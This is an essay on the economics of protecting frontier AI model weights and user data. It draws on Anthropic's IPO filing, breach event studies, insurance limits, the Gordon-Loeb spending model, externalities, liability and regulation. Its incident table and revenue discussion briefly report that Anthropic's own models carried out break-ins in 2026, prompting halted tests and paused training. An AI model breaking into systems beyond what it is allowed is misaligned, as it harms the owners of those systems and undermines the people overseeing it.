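Much of a frontier AI company's value is in its model files, which a thief can copy. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and its models are the main reason. But after a theft, Anthropic would still have its own copy, staff, computing contracts and customers. It would lose money only if the thief competed with it or caused harm that others blamed on it.

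Customers also give the provider their data, and many could leave quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but the others can spend less by sending fewer requests.

A provider can't wait for the first theft of its weights before raising its security budget, because nobody can undo the theft. By contrast, a company that spends too little on advertising can spend more the next year and recover most of what it lost.

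None of this would persuade a company that cares only about profit unless security failures also cost it money. The argument therefore depends on customers, investors and regulators punishing providers for poor security, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

### What breaches do to share prices

Researchers use event studies to measure how investors react to a breach. They estimate how much the company's share price would have moved with the market in the days around the news, then subtract that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return.

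*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews several of these studies. Campbell and colleagues found in 2003 that breaches that didn't involve confidential data had no significant effect on share prices. A 2011 study used the same approach over a longer period and found that all kinds of breach had an effect, and that share prices fell most after attacks on availability. If this also holds for AI companies, investors may react more strongly to an outage that every customer notices than to a quiet theft of know-how.

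Data breaches have small average effects on stock returns. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an abnormal return of about −0.37% around a breach and, from another study, −3.5% over one year.

Serious incidents cost more. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 incidents that companies had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as material, meaning important to investors. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, shares rose at more than a third of the companies. Technology companies did no worse than others.

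For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of 0.37% would be $3.7 billion and a fall of 3.07% about $31 billion. Those sums would pay for a great deal of security, but applying the percentages to frontier providers is hard to justify. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when these incidents happened, and a lower share price doesn't itself reduce a company's cash.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that states or insiders might steal its models and its users' data. Investors still reportedly ordered several times as many shares as were on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Shareholders who later dislike the company's security can sell, but they can't outvote its seven founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes.

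### What the best-known survey measures

The most quoted estimate of what a breach costs comes from IBM, which sells security products and services. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM funds, analyses and publishes it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average at $4.99 million, up 12% from the year before. That is the highest figure in the survey's 21 editions, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) gives the US average as about $11.5 million.

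Ponemon studied 602 organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and interviewed more than 3,550 security specialists and senior managers. The sample is large, but few of the organisations resemble a frontier provider. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so it took in the average cost of a breach, $4.99 million, about every 40 minutes. If it risked nothing worse than an average breach, it could reasonably ignore most of RAND's recommendations.

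More than 20% of the surveyed organisations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's behaviour, cost $6 million on average. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on access to AI. This doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, because organisations without a breach may lack them too.

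In IBM's original survey, only 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. Ponemon questioned 456 of the 602 again in May 2026, and 85% planned to spend more after learning what frontier AI models could do in cyberattacks, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). Buyers are evidently worried about attacks that use AI, but neither figure measures whether they would leave an AI provider that had suffered a breach, which is what would matter to the provider.

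### What insurers will cover

Insurance could give providers a reason to invest in security before anything goes wrong. An insurer that charges careless companies higher premiums makes them pay every year for a distant risk. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and afford the loss.

Insurers struggle both to cover large losses from frontier AI and to predict them. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a newspaper report summarised by the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), though one person told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker OpenAI used, said that insurers lacked enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Insurers also lack reliable data on large AI losses to help them predict future ones,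 according to the economics website EconoFact.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company has also given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses, however large), and its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

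Insurers have begun to limit their exposure further. In January 2026 ISO, an organisation that drafts standard insurance terms, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. It lets an insurer refuse to pay for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 US states. Insurers can file an exclusion with a regulator without using it. A vice president at ISO's parent company said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted ISO's versions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

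Despite these exclusions, specialised cyber policies have paid for data breaches involving AI systems, so a provider can probably still insure itself against a leak of customers' chats. Insuring against misuse of a stolen model would be much harder. Some of the new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and a thief's use is unlikely to meet either condition. Insurance therefore does most to encourage security against ordinary breaches, where companies already have the strongest reasons to invest.

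### What the cases cost the companies

The incidents at AI companies allow a more direct test. The table gives the consequences that became public.

| Case | Customers or access lost | Legal consequences | Delays and other costs | Later revenue or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT leak, 2023 | Italy, for about four weeks | €15 million fine, later annulled | Legal fees and a guarantee | The service kept growing |
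| OpenAI: stolen internal discussions, 2023 | None known | None known | None known | Any cost would lie in rivals' progress |
| xAI: Grok's hateful posts, July 2025 | A planned US government deal, reportedly; a new one followed in September | Turkey blocked some content | Account taken offline | Defence contract of up to $200 million announced six days later |
| Mercor: stolen data, 2026 | Meta paused its work indefinitely | At least seven class actions within a month | Outside investigation | Talks at twice the earlier valuation |
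| Anthropic: outsiders' use of Mythos, 2026 | None known | None known | Investigation | Revenue rose in the next two quarters |
| Anthropic: break-ins by its models, 2026 | None known | None clearly due to the break-ins alone | Tests halted, some training paused, about 150 engineers reassigned | Revenue rose 47% in the quarter of the announcement |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | None known | California's lawsuit and several state inquiries | Training pauses and a delayed large training run | Reported revenue kept rising |

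The US Federal Trade Commission also sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October 2026. The demand went well beyond the break-ins, covering consumer protection, privacy, and the safety and security of Anthropic's products.

Mercor is the clearest case of a customer punishing a company for a breach. It lost Meta as a customer, according to the headline of Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, which says the breach "cost it Meta". But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers in July 2026. Mercor was then discussing new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025, and told investors it had at least one written offer at that price. The talks were at an early stage, and Dina warns that a deal might not close.

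Meta could act quickly because other companies sell the same kind of service, and it had reason to because the stolen material may have included its own methods. A business that uses Claude or ChatGPT has fewer alternatives. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed security incidents, so such a business could hardly have switched to a leading provider that hadn't had any.

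The delays may have hurt the providers more than any fine. Anthropic paused tests after its models' break-ins, and it also postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology better against theft. Because the postponement was a precaution, it supports the argument that providers take the danger seriously. But providers might hesitate to take such precautions, because a rival that doesn't wait can release its model first.

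### Why rising revenue doesn't mean the incidents were free

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). The article's half-year and quarterly figures imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue then rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. OpenAI's revenue has also risen steeply, according to press reports, but the company has not published comparable accounts.

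These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but they don't show what revenue would have been without the incidents. If the break-ins had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $890 million, the published figure would still have been 47% higher than the previous quarter's.

Customers can also leave without it showing in an average. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who left or spent less. If customers responsible for a tenth of the original spending had left because of an incident, the rest would have had to increase their spending tenfold, rather than ninefold, to produce the same rate.

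When demand exceeds what a provider's computers can serve, a new customer may also take the capacity that a departing one frees. The provider then loses nothing at first, but the departure may reduce its revenue later, when it has more capacity to sell.

Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, when it disclosed its models' break-ins, but this isn't good evidence that customers punished it either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to strong competition from OpenAI and disappointing Claude models, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. He also cites customers' problems with data retention for Claude Fable. Anthropic retains this data to detect attacks, so part of the slowdown may have been a cost of better security.

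Some costs of a breach come months or years later. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a court may take years to decide the case. Other costs never appear in the responsible company's accounts. For example, OpenAI's revenue would be the same however long Hugging Face's security team had spent dealing with the attack.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that the market punishes poor security. Companies have lost customers, time and money, but no publicly known incident has threatened a frontier provider's survival. A confirmed theft of weights might be different, but there is no case to judge from.

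### How much a company should spend: the Gordon-Loeb model

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 that turns these considerations into a budget. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) summarises the original version, which uses the following quantities:

- *v*, the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security
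- *L*, the company's loss if the breach happens
- *z*, the amount it spends
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability of a breach after it has spent *z*

With no spending, the probability is *v* and the expected loss is *vL*. Spending reduces the probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The company chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

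It should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for *S* and found that the best *z* never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

This ceiling holds for any log-convex function, as *SECAdvisor* (2023) explains. In such a function, the percentage by which each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability never rises as spending grows. Suppose the best spending, *z*, reduces the probability to a fraction *q* of its original level. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it cuts the remaining probability by a proportion of 1/(*qvL*). Every earlier dollar cut it by at least that proportion. The total reduction on a logarithmic scale is −ln *q*, so *z*/(*qvL*) can't be greater than −ln *q*. The best spending is therefore at most −*q* ln *q* times the expected loss. That multiple is never more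 than 1/*e*, which it reaches when *q* is also 1/*e*.

A hypothetical provider has a 10% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million a year, so the ceiling is about $74 million.

Suppose also that every $74 million it spends cuts the remaining probability by 63%. The provider then does best by spending $74 million, which lowers the probability from 10% to 3.7% and its expected loss from $200 million to $74 million. It avoids $126 million of expected losses and is $53 million better off after paying for the security.

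The 37% figure is a ceiling, not a recommendation, and the best amount to spend is lower if security costs more or achieves less. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that a company whose systems are already well protected may do best to spend nothing more. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of functions, protecting a system becomes extremely expensive as the probability of a breach approaches 1.

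### When the 37% ceiling fails

The model omits much of what makes AI security difficult. According to *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015), it covers one asset and one period, and leaves out network effects and non-financial benefits. A frontier provider has many assets, and an intruder can use one to reach another. A shielded data centre also takes years to build. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds that the model doesn't account for new technology that changes what security spending can achieve. AI models that write exploits or find flaws for defenders are one such technology.

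The 37% ceiling also has mathematical exceptions. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed a breach function that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but required spending up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing those conditions slightly, he found examples close to 100%. The ceiling holds if the breach function is also log-convex, a condition that excludes his examples.

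Protection for model weights may well break that condition. While a spare copy sits on a poorly secured test server, money spent on the main servers does little against a skilled thief. Securing that last copy can reduce the risk more than all the earlier measures did. Against a state, several layers of defence may achieve almost nothing until the company adds the rest.

The original Gordon-Loeb model also assumes a fixed probability of attack, whereas real attackers react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who compares the value of the target with the cost of reaching it. Enough security can make an attack unprofitable, so a defender may have good reason to invest up to the whole potential loss *L*. A slight change in the system's initial vulnerability can also move the best budget from nothing to a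 very large amount. The study finds that the Gordon-Loeb model recommends too little investment over a broad range of vulnerability levels.

In the example, *L* is $2 billion, so the attacker model could in principle justify a budget far above $74 million. The attacker model applies best to criminals and rival companies, which want a profit. A state that wants an AI model for military reasons may continue even when the theft costs more than anyone would pay for the weights.

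For frontier AI, the inputs to either model are also guesses. There is no confirmed theft of a closed AI model, so nobody can derive a 10% yearly probability from past cases. The two models are more useful for comparing situations than for setting an exact budget.

### The losses of everyone else

The most important comparison is between the provider's own losses from a theft and the total losses to everyone. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people other than the decision-maker.

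If the theft in the example also caused $20 billion of harm to others, the total loss would be $22 billion and the expected loss $2.2 billion a year. The ceiling on security spending would rise from $74 million to about $809 million. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include harm to others in 2015, and found that the extra spending should be at most 37% of that expected harm.

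If each $74 million spent on security still cuts the remaining probability of a breach by 63%, the best amount for society to spend is about $250 million, which is again below the ceiling. The next table also includes a provider that expects to pay a tenth of other people's losses, for instance because courts would sometimes hold it liable.

| Losses the provider takes into account | Total considered | Ceiling | Best spending in the example | Remaining yearly probability |
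|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $2 billion | $74 million | $74 million | 3.7% |
| Its own and a tenth of other people's | $4 billion | $147 million | $125 million | 1.8% |
| Its own and all of other people's | $22 billion | $809 million | $250 million | 0.3% |

Raising the security budget from $74 million to $250 million would cost the provider $176 million. It would reduce other people's expected losses by about $669 million, but the provider's own by only $67 million. A company that considered only its own interests would refuse, even though the spending would save far more than it cost overall. The provider would have more reason to spend if it expected a breach to lose it more revenue, but that expected loss would have to be much larger to justify the extra $176 million.

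In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would protect other people but reduce its revenue.

Providers sometimes do more than profit requires. Their employees may care about the consequences, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors can therefore approve the $250 million budget in the example without breaching their duty to shareholders. They don't have to approve it, though, and under Delaware law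 only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

### Making the provider count other people's losses

Liability makes a provider pay for the harm it causes and lets it find the cheapest way to prevent that harm. It works well when victims can identify the cause, as Hugging Face could. But if a criminal steals someone's hospital records with the help of a copied model, that person might never find out which model it was. In the example, if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, liability raises the provider's spending from $74 million to $125 million, which is half the best amount.

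Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. thezvi reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the hypothetical $20 billion. A smaller provider could go bankrupt before paying that much, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed any company's wealth. Requiring providers to hold insurance would normally solve this, but insurers aren't offering enough cover.

Regulation can require protection before anyone suffers harm, which is useful when a theft can't be undone. It also applies to competitors in the same market, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a careless one will overtake it. The $250 million in the example would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. But the penalty for breaking the rules has to be more than a company saves by breaking them. California's limit of $1 million per violation is far too low for that unless a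 court counts many violations. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would have been $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but about $1 billion on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

A regulator may choose the wrong measures or update them too slowly, and its rules don't bind every foreign developer. It can reduce the risk of wrong or outdated measures by requiring a result, such as resistance to a particular class of attacker, and having independent testers check it. For the theft of weights, such rules are more promising than liability because they don't depend on a victim tracing the harm to the stolen weights.

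Large customers can demand better security without waiting for a law. Anthropic's five biggest accounts provided about 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or some $3.6 billion, so they can insist on audits, short data retention and the right to leave after a breach. Their influence is shrinking, though, as their combined share was 36% in the first quarter. They will also mainly ask for protection of their own data. A bank has little commercial reason to pay more to stop a foreign state from stealing the model it uses. Governments do have a reason to pay for this, so they could make protection of the weights a condition of their contracts.

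Everyone benefits when a dangerous model stays out of criminals' hands, so public funding would make those who benefit from security pay for it. But a grant to a company with $131 billion would largely replace money it could spend itself. Governments would get more from paying for things no provider can buy alone, such as intelligence about state attackers and secure-chip research that all providers could use. They could also help companies vet staff.
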